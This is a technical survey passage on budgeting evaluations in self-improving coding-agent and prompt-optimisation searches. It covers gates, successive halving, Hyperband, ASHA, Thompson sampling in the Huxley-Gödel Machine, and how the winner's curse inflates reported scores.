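GEPA improves the written instructions in a system built on language models and leaves the rest of the code alone. In the terms used for coding agents, it changes only the prompts in the scaffold. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, split the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. Each round goes as follows:

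1. The search picks a parent from its pool of candidates.
2. The parent runs a minibatch, a small random draw of tasks from the feedback set.
3. A language model reads the results and rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
4. The child runs the same minibatch.
5. If the child's average beats the parent's, it joins the pool and runs the whole validation set. Otherwise the search drops it.

Comparing a child with its own parent removes the need for a fixed threshold such as 40%. The score to beat rises as the search improves, and the method works for both strong and weak models. The child and parent also face the same tasks, so an easy minibatch helps them equally. But according to *AdaGEPA* (2026), a later variant, a child that only equals its parent's average does not advance. If each task is pass/fail and the parent solved the whole minibatch, no child can advance, and the runs used to test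 it are wasted.

The check also saves fewer runs than one might expect. Let $b$ be the size of the minibatch, $n$ the size of the validation set, and $q$ the share of children that pass. A round then takes $2b + qn$ runs on average. If $b$ is 5, $n$ is 100 and a quarter of children pass, the average round takes 35 runs, compared with 105 if every child went straight to validation. Of those 35 runs, 25 are still for validation. Agrawal and colleagues found that most of GEPA's runs were for validation, and that it needed only 79 to 737 runs on feedback tasks to reach its best results. They suggest using smaller or changing validation sets to reduce the number of runs further.

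GEPA avoids uneven scores in return for the extra evaluation, because every candidate in its pool has run the full validation set. The method needs this because it picks parents from the candidates with the best score on each validation task. A candidate that had skipped half the tasks could not compete for the best score on those.

A gate also limits how much of a search can run in parallel, since each child has to wait for its parent. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) eases this limit by drawing several parents per step and writing several children for each. With three parents and four children each, twelve children take the minibatch check at the same time, and those that pass go through validation together. The search then adapts to the validation results less often, so it should overfit the validation tasks less.

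### What a search loses by dropping weak candidates

GEPA drops a child that fails to beat its parent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps it. In its SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A strict check against the parent would probably have ended that line of descent at round 4. The scores are noisy, so either candidate may have been as good as its parent, but then the strict check would have dropped a sound candidate because of an unlucky test.

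*Beneath the Surface* reports a more systematic test. Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions about which candidates to keep in 16 finished searches, covering four methods, two benchmarks and two scaffolds. They compared each method's own rule with a stricter one, which required a higher average success rate than the current best version's and allowed only a small average loss on tasks that version had handled. Separate tests, which neither rule used, identified the best candidate in each search. The original rules had kept that candidate in 15 of the 16 searches, while the stricter rule kept it in six.

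A rule that keeps every candidate never loses the best one, so Wang and colleagues also gave less credit to rules that kept many. On that measure, the stricter rule did worse with the scaffold whose inner code the search could edit, and better with the one where it could change only the outer layer, such as prompts and configuration. The improvement came from cases where the best version was the unmodified starting agent and the strict rule kept nothing else. The result supports keeping weak candidates in a search that rewrites an agent's own code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

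However, the method Wang and colleagues built from their findings accepts a child only if it scores higher than its parent on about 20 validation tasks, or matches its parent's score at lower cost. The method had the highest average success rate in all four settings. But it also changed how the search picks parents, diagnoses failures and writes edits, and each setting had only one run, so the strict acceptance rule may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

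## Successive halving and task-by-task allocation

A fixed threshold such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 40% stops being useful once nearly every agent passes it. Successive halving needs no threshold. It gives every candidate in a group a short test, drops the worse half, gives the rest a longer test, and repeats until one remains.

Successive halving comes from research on best-arm identification, in which a player has a limited number of pulls to find out which of several slot machines, or "arms," pays best, and only the final choice counts. In an agent search, each candidate is a machine and each task run is a pull. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied the method to hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training a model, such as how fast it learns. In their version, each pull trains a model a little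 longer.

### How halving spends a budget

The inputs are a pool of $n$ candidates and a budget of $B$ task runs. Halving 16 candidates down to one takes four rounds, and in general the number of rounds is $\log_2 n$, rounded up. Each round gets an equal share of the budget, which the survivors divide equally. If $|S_k|$ candidates are still in the pool in round $k$, each of them gets

$$r_k=\left\lfloor \frac{B}{|S_k|\,\lceil\log_2 n\rceil}\right\rfloor$$

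new runs, where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means rounding down and $\lceil\;\rceil$ rounding up. The algorithm then ranks the survivors on all their results so far and drops the worse half.

A variant of this schedule doubles each survivor's total from one round to the next:

| Round | Candidates | Tasks per candidate so far | New task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 200 |
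| 4 | 2 | 200 | 200 |

The total is 1,000 task runs, compared with 3,200 for testing all 16 candidates on 200 tasks. Part of the saving comes from reusing earlier results, which works if each longer test contains the shorter one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench steps. Without reuse, the total would be 1,600. The equal split would divide the same 1,000 runs into four rounds of 250, so the first cut would come after 15 tasks instead of 25, and the two finalists would be tested on 233 tasks instead of 200.

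### When halving finds the best candidate

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving returns the best candidate if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that a candidate's measured score gets closer to its final score as the runs add up. Two candidates are safe to compare once each measurement is off by less than half the gap between their final scores, because then even errors in opposite directions cannot reverse the order. Let $t_i$ be the number of runs it takes to reach that point for the best candidate and the $i$-th best. Halving is certain to succeed if

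$$B > 2\,\lceil\log_2 n\rceil\;\max_{i\ge 2}\; i\,(1+t_i)$$

Uniform testing, which gives every candidate the same number of runs, needs $n\,t_2$ runs in the worst case. Suppose it takes 100 runs of each to tell the best candidate from the second best, and the others are weak enough that this pair determines the budget. With 16 candidates, the guarantee for halving requires 1,616 runs, while uniform testing needs 1,600. With 80 candidates, halving requires 2,828 and uniform testing 8,000. The proven saving appears only in large pools, though halving may do better than its guarantee in small ones. Two of Jamieson and Talwalkar's three experiments used larger pools, of 64 and 100 settings. With 64 settings for a film-recommendation model, uniform testing took two to eight times as long as halving to reach the same error.

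The guarantee requires that all the candidates exist at the start, that a candidate's results not depend on which others the algorithm chose to test, and that each score settle towards a fixed value. An agent's pass rate does settle as it runs more tasks, but an unlucky streak is always possible, so for agents the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Nobody knows $t_i$ in advance either, since it depends on the gaps between candidates, which the search is meant to measure. We therefore cannot confirm that the budget was large enough or that the winner is the best candidate. For this situation, Jamieson and Talwalkar offer the weaker assurance that halving cannot do much worse than uniform testing with the same budget.

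### Halving compared with a gate

Halving ranks candidates against each other, while a gate compares each one with a threshold. The number of runs halving uses is therefore known in advance, whatever the candidates' quality. If all 16 candidates in the example solve about 60% of tasks, a 40% gate passes nearly all of them and the search uses up to 3,200 runs, while halving still uses 1,000. If all 16 are broken, halving still uses 1,000 runs and returns a broken agent, whereas a ten-task validity gate would stop the search after 160.

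A search can also gate each candidate as soon as it arrives, but it must wait for the rest of the group before halving. It could use a validity gate to remove broken candidates, then halving to choose among those that work.

### Hyperband and the length of the first test

Halving still requires a choice between starting many candidates on short tests and starting a few on long ones. Short tests are the better choice if good candidates stand out early. If the candidates are closely matched, a short test will drop some of the best ones. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, point out that people usually have to make this choice without knowing which case they are in. Their method, Hyperband, hedges by running halving several times, each time with new candidates and a different starting length. For an agent search with 200 tasks and about 1,000 runs per schedule, it might look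 like this:

| Candidates | Schedule | Task runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 on 25 tasks, 8 on 50, 4 on 100, 2 on 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 on 50 tasks, 5 on 100, 2 on 200 | 950 |
| 7 | 7 on 100 tasks, 3 on 200 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5 on 200 tasks | 1,000 |

Hyperband returns the candidate with the best result from any of the schedules. The last schedule drops no candidates early, so it still works if short tests are misleading. Running all the schedules takes about four times as many task runs as running one. The total here is 3,950, slightly more than the 3,690 estimated above for the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole run on SWE-bench.

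Whether it helps to run several schedules, as Hyperband does, depends on the problem. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, the best of five schedules had a first test of intermediate length, and Hyperband nearly matched it. On two harder image datasets, repeating the schedule with the shortest first test beat every other method, including Hyperband.

### Candidates that arrive one at a time

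Ordinary halving cannot drop any candidate until the whole group has finished the round, so machines sit idle during the slowest tests. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed this wait with asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA. In ASHA, each test length is a rung. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a candidate that ranks in the top fraction of its rung so far (for example, the top half) and has not yet moved up. If there is one, the machine gives it the next longer test, and otherwise it starts a new candidate on the bottom rung. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the rungs grow without a preset size.

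Suppose eight candidates arrive in turn and score 30%, 40%, 35%, 38%, 45%, 20%, 10% and 15% on the first test, and ASHA promotes the top half, rounding down:

- After two arrivals, the top half is one candidate, and the 40% candidate moves up.
- After three, the top half is still one candidate, so the 35% candidate stays put.
- After four, the 38% candidate is in the top two and moves up.
- After five, the 45% candidate moves up. The 38% candidate is now third of five, and its promotion looks like a mistake.
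- The next two arrivals change nothing.
- After eight, the top half is four candidates, and the 35% candidate finally moves up.

Li and colleagues estimate that among $n$ candidates on the bottom rung, about $\sqrt{n}$ move up by mistake, or roughly ten when $n$ is 100. In their tests on a single machine, these mistakes made no real difference to the result. With 25 machines, ASHA found a good setting 1.5 times as fast as ordinary halving on one problem. Its lead was larger on another, where training times varied widely and ordinary halving spent more time waiting. Agents' task runs also vary in length, so ASHA would probably bring a similar benefit to an agent search.

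The Darwin Gödel Machine's ranking rule gives the full test to a candidate that ranks in the archive's top two. Like ASHA, it compares each new candidate with the scores so far, but it is applied to each candidate only once. ASHA can return to a candidate it passed over, as it did with the 35% candidate in the example.

### Why a self-improving search is not a fixed pool

ASHA can add candidates during the search, but its estimate of how many it promotes by mistake assumes that all candidates come from the same distribution. This holds in hyperparameter tuning, where new settings are sampled from a fixed distribution. But a self-improving search generates new candidates from the survivors of earlier tests, so each test result affects which candidates exist later.

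This limits how many improvements a search can build on one another. Halving 16 children of the starting agent finds the best single edit, and building on that edit takes another 16 children and another 1,000 task runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 3,690 runs would be enough for three such generations, so the final agent would have at most three successive edits. The system's actual search tested 80 candidates two at a time, which allows up to 40 successive edits in principle.

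The changing source of candidates also undermines Hyperband's hedge. If later candidates descend from better parents, the schedule that runs last has the best candidates and may win for that reason alone, whatever the length of its first test. Running the schedules at the same time avoids this, but then none can build on another's results.

The most serious problem is that dropping a candidate also loses its descendants. A rejected learning rate would have had no descendants, but a weak agent may contain a useful tool that a later edit turns into a large gain. Halving selects for the candidate with the best score, whereas a self-improving search also needs candidates that lead to good ones. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, compared the score used to judge each agent in a finished search with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and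 SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44. An agent's own score therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. The figures are imprecise because a search tree contains few agents with descendants, and the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

A search can avoid the loss by stopping tests on a weak agent without discarding it. Zhang and colleagues keep weak agents in the archive as possible parents. A search can also wait to use halving until the pool stops changing. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use halving only to choose among the finished candidates.

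### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: testing one task at a time

Successive halving decides which candidates to keep only at the end of each round, while other bandit methods choose again after every pull. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, two of the latter reached a low error with a quarter to half of the training steps that most other methods needed. They still took longer overall than halving, because measuring the model's error after every step took longer than the training. Agent search avoids this problem because each task run ends in a pass or a fail and needs no further measurement.

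The Huxley-Gödel Machine spends its budget in single task runs. At each step, it either runs one more task with an existing agent or creates a new agent. It creates one whenever

$$N^{\alpha}\ge m$$

where $N$ is the number of task runs so far, $m$ is the number of agents, and $\alpha$ is 0.6 in the experiments. Otherwise, it runs a test. After 100 task runs, the rule allows about 16 agents, and after 800 about 55. New agents become rarer as the search goes on. With 10 agents in the tree, the search makes about eight task runs before adding another, and with 50 agents about 23.

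Wang and colleagues took this rule from work on bandit problems with an unlimited supply of machines, each drawn independently. They note that this theory does not account for the tree structure of a self-improving search, in which a child resembles its parent. If later children tend to be better than earlier ones, the best rule might create more agents than this one does.

### Choosing which agent to test

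The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test. It represents its uncertainty about each agent's true pass rate with a Beta distribution. After $s$ passes and $f$ fails, the distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$, with mean $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. For an untested agent, every pass rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The search draws one random number from each agent's distribution and tests the agent with the highest draw. Strong agents are chosen often because their distributions are centered higher, and little-tested agents are chosen fairly often because theirs are wide.

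Suppose one agent has passed 24 of 60 tasks and another is new. In a draw between the two, the new agent wins 60% of the time. Its chance falls to 36% if it fails its first task, to 13% after three straight failures, and to below 1% after nine. Wang and colleagues use a similar case to criticise earlier searches, which keep testing a new agent that has failed nine tasks in a row while an older agent with some successes gets no further tests.

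The draws become less random as the budget runs out. The search multiplies both numbers in each belief by $\tau$, the total budget divided by what remains of it, which narrows every distribution. When a tenth of the budget is left, $\tau$ is 10 and a new agent's belief is centred on 50%. Its draw is higher than that of the agent with 24 passes out of 60 about 80% of the time, but only about 20% of the time once it has failed one task. Late in the search, a new agent's chances therefore depend heavily on its first task, which the search picks at random. Fu and colleagues object that an agent can look good because it got easy tasks.

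The same method chooses which agent to edit, except that the counts include the agent's descendants. Wang and colleagues call an agent and all its descendants a clade. For example, an agent may have passed 3 of 10 tasks, one of its children 30 of 50, and the other 2 of 10. The clade has 35 passes out of 70, so its rate is 50%, although the agent's own rate is 30%. Strong agents get more tests, so they count for more in the total, and a few bad children lower a good parent's clade rate only a little. Clade rates had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, weighting each agent by the number of test results behind its rate. These calculations left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so the clade rate did not include the score it was compared with.

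### Choosing the final agent

The search finally returns the agent whose belief has the highest value at a chosen percentile. Wang and colleagues set this percentile to 1, presumably meaning the first percentile, since the hundredth is 100% for every agent. The first percentile is a pass rate that the agent very probably exceeds. It is about 43% for an agent with 8 passes out of 10 and about 45% for one with 36 out of 60. The search would therefore return the second agent, although its measured score is 60% and the first agent's is 80%. This makes the search less likely to choose an agent that did well by luck on a few tries.

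The formula for this step uses the regularised incomplete beta function, which gives the probability that the pass rate is below a given value. The description in words requires the inverse of that function, so a reimplementation that copies the formula would not match the description.

Caution about short records is especially useful here because the search runs many tasks in parallel and easy tasks tend to finish sooner, so an agent's first results are better than its later ones. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks and then fall back quickly, an effect that had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. A search with 800 task runs and 55 agents averages fewer than 15 runs per agent, so most agents probably never get past that early stage. Strong agents get more runs than average, which protects the choice of the final agent from this bias more than the choice of what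 to test next.

### Reported scores

Wang and colleagues compared three searches that started from the same agent and had 800 task runs each. SICA always edits the best agent so far and tests each new agent on every task.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

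The SWE-bench scores correspond to 24, 30, 32 and 34 tasks solved, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks. SICA's result on this benchmark comes from an incomplete search that hit repeated errors after 360 task runs.

The Polyglot scores appear to come from 59 tasks, the number of different tasks on the Darwin Gödel Machine's two Polyglot lists. All four scores match whole numbers of passes out of 59 (12, 15, 16 and 18), and three don't match any whole number of passes out of the full 225. The lead was again two tasks. Fu and colleagues compare the 30.5% with SIFT's 31.1%, but they measured SIFT on all 225 tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

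Wang and colleagues report one score per method and benchmark, with no spread across repeated searches, so a lead of two tasks could easily be chance. The limit of 800 task runs also leaves out self-edits, which used a larger model than the tasks did. Under its rule, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would have written about 55 agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine could have tested 13 on 60 tasks each, or somewhat more if some were broken and stopped early. If a self-edit costs as much as ten task runs, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search would have cost the equivalent of 1,350 task runs and the Darwin Gödel Machine's about 930. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used fewer CPU hours, but those do not measure the cost of the models.

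A larger experiment gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine 8,000 task runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, or 41 more tasks. By the creation rule, this budget could have covered about 220 agents with an average of 36 runs each, while full tests would have used it up after 16 agents. The gain is too large to be mostly chance, though the search chose the agent using the same tasks. No other method had the same budget, so the experiment shows that the whole search works but provides little evidence on whether its way of allocating tests is better.

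Wang and colleagues also tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task set that shares 93 tasks with SWE-bench Verified. On the 207 tasks new to the search, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the final agent.

### How much of the gain comes from the allocation

The Huxley-Gödel Machine differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine in how it tests agents, picks parents and chooses the final agent, so the scores above reflect the combined effect of all three. Darzi and colleagues tested parent selection alone. In their version, every child runs all the tasks that guide the search, 48 on HumanEval+ or 64 on Polyglot, so there is no task-by-task allocation. They scored the final agents from all 12 repeats on held-out tasks.

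The agents it returned beat the starting agent in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.7 to 6.6 points. They also beat a method that preferred children of high-scoring parents, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But that method used most of its budget to fit its scoring formula, so it could test only 24 children in the main search, compared with 144 or 176. The extra children may account for much of the difference.

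*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing between testing and editing but changes how the edits are made. The parent can now compare its failures on several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch handled the same task. With a newer Qwen model running the tasks, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. Task-by-task allocation can therefore support a very large gain, but showing that the same edits would have done worse with staged tests would require comparing the two ways of testing with everything else held the same.

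## Selection noise and the inflated score of the winner

Staged gates, successive halving and task-by-task allocation all rely on scores from a few dozen task runs, sometimes fewer than ten. Run-to-run variation and the choice of tasks make some scores too high and others too low. A search that picks the candidate with the highest score therefore tends to pick a lucky one, whose score overstates its ability. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse, and it grows as the search tests more candidates.

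### How far off one score can be

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If the $n$ tasks in a test are a random sample from a large benchmark and the candidate runs each task once, then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta$ is the candidate's true score. The error is largest when the true score is 50%. It is then 15.8 points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

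This formula covers both run-to-run variation and the choice of tasks. With $p_j$ as the chance of passing task $j$, it splits as follows:

$$\theta(1-\theta)=\underbrace{\text{average of }p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{run-to-run variation}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }p_j}_{\text{choice of tasks}}$$

Suppose a candidate passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its true score is 50%, and the variance of 0.25 per task splits into 0.09 from run-to-run variation and 0.16 from the choice of tasks. On 60 tasks, these give standard errors of 3.9 and 5.2 points. The squares of the errors add, so the total standard error is 6.5 points.

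The noise between candidates that run the same 60 tasks is therefore smaller than 6.5 points. An easy set of tasks raises all their scores, so it barely affects the ranking unless the candidates are good at different tasks.

Measurements on real agents agree with the example. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested the same agents on 53 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The median standard deviation between tests of one agent ranged from 3.5 to 4.0 points across three models. The unmodified agents solved between 54% and 72% of the tasks, for which the formula gives 6.1 to 6.8 points. The measured standard deviation was a little under 60% of the formula's figure.

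### How often the 40% gate is wrong

A SWE-bench candidate passes the Darwin Gödel Machine's 40% threshold if it solves at least 25 of the 60 tasks. If those 60 were a random sample, a candidate with a true score of 35% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true score of 45% would fail about 26% of the time. But the 60 tasks come from only two projects, and a candidate that is weak on those two would fail more often than these estimates.

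The gate does better if we count only run-to-run variation. If a candidate's chance of solving each task is either 90% or 10%, it passes about 7% of the time when its average over these 60 tasks is 35%, and about 86% of the time when its average is 45%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a threshold of 35% and a random sample of tasks, the stronger candidate would pass 92% of the time, but the weaker one would also pass 45% of the time. Wrongly passing a candidate leads to 140 more task runs, which cost about $817. Wrongly failing one adds no immediate cost, but the candidate never gets the longer test that could show it to be the best agent in the archive.

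On Polyglot, if the best agent's 38% pass rate also held on the ten gate tasks, it had only a 32% chance of getting the five passes it needed, so the gate would stop about two in three equally good agents.

### Why the highest score is too high

Imagine $K$ candidates that all have the same true score $\theta$. Each measured score is $\theta$ plus a random error, and the search reports the highest. On average that is

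$$\theta + e_K\times\text{SE}$$

where $e_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.16 for 40 and 2.43 for 80. With 40 equal candidates, each tested on its own random sample of tasks, the results are:

| Tasks per candidate | Standard error at a 50% solve rate | Average excess of the best of 40 |
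|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 33 points |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 8 points |

If a search tested 40 agents on 60 tasks each, and every agent had a true solve rate of 50%, the winner would score about 64%. If all the agents ran the same tasks and the noise were 60% as large, as on Terminal-Bench, the winner's score would be about 8 points too high.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 200-task test reduces the bias because 140 of the tasks are new. If luck raised a candidate's score by 14 points on the first 60 tasks and did not affect its score on the rest, its combined score is 4.2 points too high. Its score on the new tasks alone would not include that luck.

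Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of $q$. The winner's measured score then exceeds the group's average by $e_K\sqrt{q^2+\text{SE}^2}$, and luck accounts for the fraction

$$\frac{\text{SE}^2}{q^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

of that lead. If $q$ and the standard error are both 6.5 points, the best of 40 appears to be 20 points above average, and really is 10 points above. The best candidate in the group is really about 14 points above average, so noise has cost the search four points as well as inflating the score it reports.

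Zeng and colleagues tested 100 skills, which are written instructions added to an agent's prompt, to separate luck from ability. They ran each skill 16 times on each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks and estimated how often the best skill for each task succeeds. A skill picked at random had an estimated success rate of 49.2%, compared with 61.8% for the best of 100. When they repeated the calculation with simulated skills that all had the same success rate, the best of 100 still reached 58.4%. So about nine points of the 12.6-point gap would have appeared even if every skill were equally good. The remaining 3.4 points are an estimate of the real difference, and this estimate ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points when the researchers changed one setting in the estimation method.

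### Scores that fell on a second test

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the score rose from 14.0% for the starting agent to 38.0% for the best one on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then tested both agents on the full set of 225 tasks, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain shrank by about a third, from 24 points to 16.5. The starting agent's score hardly changed, which makes sense because the search had not picked it for its score.

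The full set includes the 50 search tasks. If the best agent solved 19 of those again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. On the same assumption, the starting agent solved 14.3% of them, so the gain on tasks outside the main search set would be about 14 points.

The 7.3-point fall could be an ordinary fluctuation, since the standard error of a 50-task score at 38% is 6.9 points. The three repeated Polyglot searches, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, don't rule out a bias. The repeats probably used the search tasks too, because scores of 38%, 42% and 42%, all possible on 50 tasks, give exactly those figures. If the winner's curse adds a similar amount to the winning score of every search, the results will agree with each other and all be too high.

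The best evidence that much of the gain is real comes from testing agents on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop them. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent from the Polyglot search. The Polyglot agent gained less in the other direction, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

Zeng and colleagues found a case in which the whole gain disappeared on retesting. They ran eight searches with GEPA and eight with SkillOpt-Lite, which repeatedly edits a single document of instructions. Both methods scored each version once on 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, so each task was worth 5.6 points. The recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end of the searches, which is less than two tasks. When the researchers tested every version eight more times on the same tasks, the change from the starting version was between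 +0.4 and −3.2 points. Because the tasks were the same, the difference came from the searches accepting versions with lucky runs, not from the choice of tasks.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a similar fall in an evolutionary search over ways of combining small language models to write code. The search scored each design once on 25 problems, so solving one problem by luck added four points. Scores averaged over five runs were 5–7% lower. The design that did best on the five-run test did not come from the search with the highest reported score.

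*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares three methods of searching for scaffolds that answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two are published methods, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and the third is a baseline that asks a language model for 50 unrelated scaffolds and keeps the best scorer. Each method chose its winner by running each scaffold three times on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, all three winners' accuracy fell by more than 10%.

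The 2025 questions may be harder. To check, the researchers tested two handmade scaffolds that ask the model the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer. Their scores fell by only about 5%, and both beat all three winners on the 2025 questions. The winning scaffolds also scored lower when the researchers ran them ten times on the 2024 questions, so their original scores had included some luck.

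By the formula for the best of $K$, the winner's curse seems large enough to explain the rest of the fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points takes more than 60 runs of each question, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three runs. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about five points better than it is.

### A winner whose main change was switched off

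Fu and colleagues ran two SIFT searches on Terminal-Bench. Each search could create up to 30 agents and tested them on a fixed random sample of 50 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. One search used SIFT's judge, a model that compares agents' code, to help decide which agents to develop and test, and the other had no judge. Afterwards, the researchers ran the full benchmark three times on the starting agent and three selected agents.

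| Agent | Score during the search | Average of three full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 (28%) | 29.2% |
| Top scorer, search with judge | 19 of 50 (38%) | 28.1% |
| Top scorer, search without judge | 19 of 50 (38%) | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 (36%) | 36.7% |

Both top scorers had seemed to gain ten points but turned out to be no better than the starting agent. Luck alone could produce such scores. If a search tested 20 agents all as good as the starting agent, the best would score between about 36% and 41%, depending on how much of the noise the shared tasks removed.

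The full benchmark consists of the 50 search tasks and 39 others. If the top scorer from the search with the judge had solved 19 of the search tasks every time, it would have solved only six of the others, half as many as the starting agent by the same calculation. More likely, the agent was lucky on the search tasks and could not repeat its score.

This agent's main addition was a checker that wrote tests based on the task's instructions and let the agent try again if its solution failed them. But the checker was off by default, so it didn't run during the agent's evaluation. The agent had also rewritten its command-line tool, which was supposed to remember earlier commands but started a new session each time. The judge noticed both problems in the code and wrote that the checker "likely does nothing on default runs".

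The judge's first choice had a command-line tool that kept its session, with time limits and shortened output, and its prompt encouraged at most two rounds of checking. Its score held up on the full tests, and its lead over the starting agent was 7.5 points, roughly two to three standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that this agent is better than the starting one, but Fu and colleagues ran only one search with this judge and one without, so it is weaker evidence of how often choosing by judge would find a better agent than choosing by score.

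### What more reliable scores cost

Testing the winner on fresh tasks is the cheapest way to get an accurate final score. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's winner, a test on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks outside its 200-task test would have cost about $1,750, or 8% of the cost of the search, with a standard error of 2.9 points. On Polyglot, a full test with o3-mini cost about $19.

Fresh tasks give an unbiased score only if they aren't used to choose the winner. If a team tested ten equally good finalists on the same 300 fresh tasks and reported the best score, that score would be up to 4.5 points too high. Fresh tasks also can't improve the choice the search has already made.

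Repeating the same tasks reduces only run-to-run variation. For the candidate that passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, 240 runs give a standard error of 5.5 points if they cover 60 tasks four times each, and 3.2 points if they cover 240 different tasks once. Repetition makes more sense on small benchmarks. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of each question when reporting a final score.

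They don't recommend this many runs for every candidate, because reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would take more than 20 times as much evaluation as the usual test. They suggest a short test for all scaffolds and more runs for the top 20%, which they estimate would take half as much evaluation as a longer test for all. With this change and a different way of comparing scores, the simple baseline found a scaffold about as good as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

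The search in *RRSI* (2026) allows for noise when accepting candidates. It runs each task two to four times and rejects any candidate that scores more than a set tolerance below a reference score. The tolerance was based on measured noise and was 0.4, 1.7 or 2.0 points, depending on the experiment. If a candidate's gain is no larger than the tolerance, the decision depends on other factors, such as whether the candidate costs less to run or contains a new kind of mechanism. This prevents the search from treating every small difference as an improvement or a failure. But if the reference is the highest score so far, it probably includes some luck, and a tolerance of 0.4 points would leave little room for that.

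Comparing two search methods takes even more runs, because each search produces a different agent. Zeng and colleagues write $\sigma^2$ for the variance between tests of one agent and $\tau^2$ for the variance between the true scores of agents from separate searches. If a team tests each final agent $M$ times, the number of searches per method that it needs to detect a difference of $\Delta$ is about

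$$N \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2/M)}{\Delta^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In nine papers on improving agents, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size on Terminal-Bench would take 23 searches per method if the team tested each final agent once, but only about three if it tested each one many times. None of the 171 results in the survey came with an estimate of variance.

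### DarwinX and held-out reporting

*DarwinX* (Dai, Tan et al., 2026) uses repeated runs during the search and held-out tasks at the end. It improves the scaffold of Monet, a private Salesforce agent. On Terminal-Bench, it first ran each new version three times per task on a changing subset of the tasks, then ran the promising versions five times per task on all 89. New versions enter the archive easily, but before one can become a parent, DarwinX also checks that it can still solve tasks that earlier versions in its line had solved.

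Even so, scores during the search were far too high on TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark. DarwinX developed the agent on 94 tasks, and the agent's score on the subset used for screening rose from 50.5% to 100%, a gain of 49.5 points. On 41 held-out tasks, the improved agent solved 28 (68.3%) and the original solved 25 (61.0%), a gain of 7.3 points. DarwinX changed the screening subset during the search, so part of the 49.5-point gain may come from the change in tasks.

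The gain of three tasks is uncertain, since the standard error of a score near 65% on 41 tasks is about 7.4 points. Dai and colleagues describe their one-task lead over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as suggestive rather than decisive. With GPT-5.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.8, the improved agent also solved three more tasks than the original, but it did worse than Terminus-2, a simple baseline agent.

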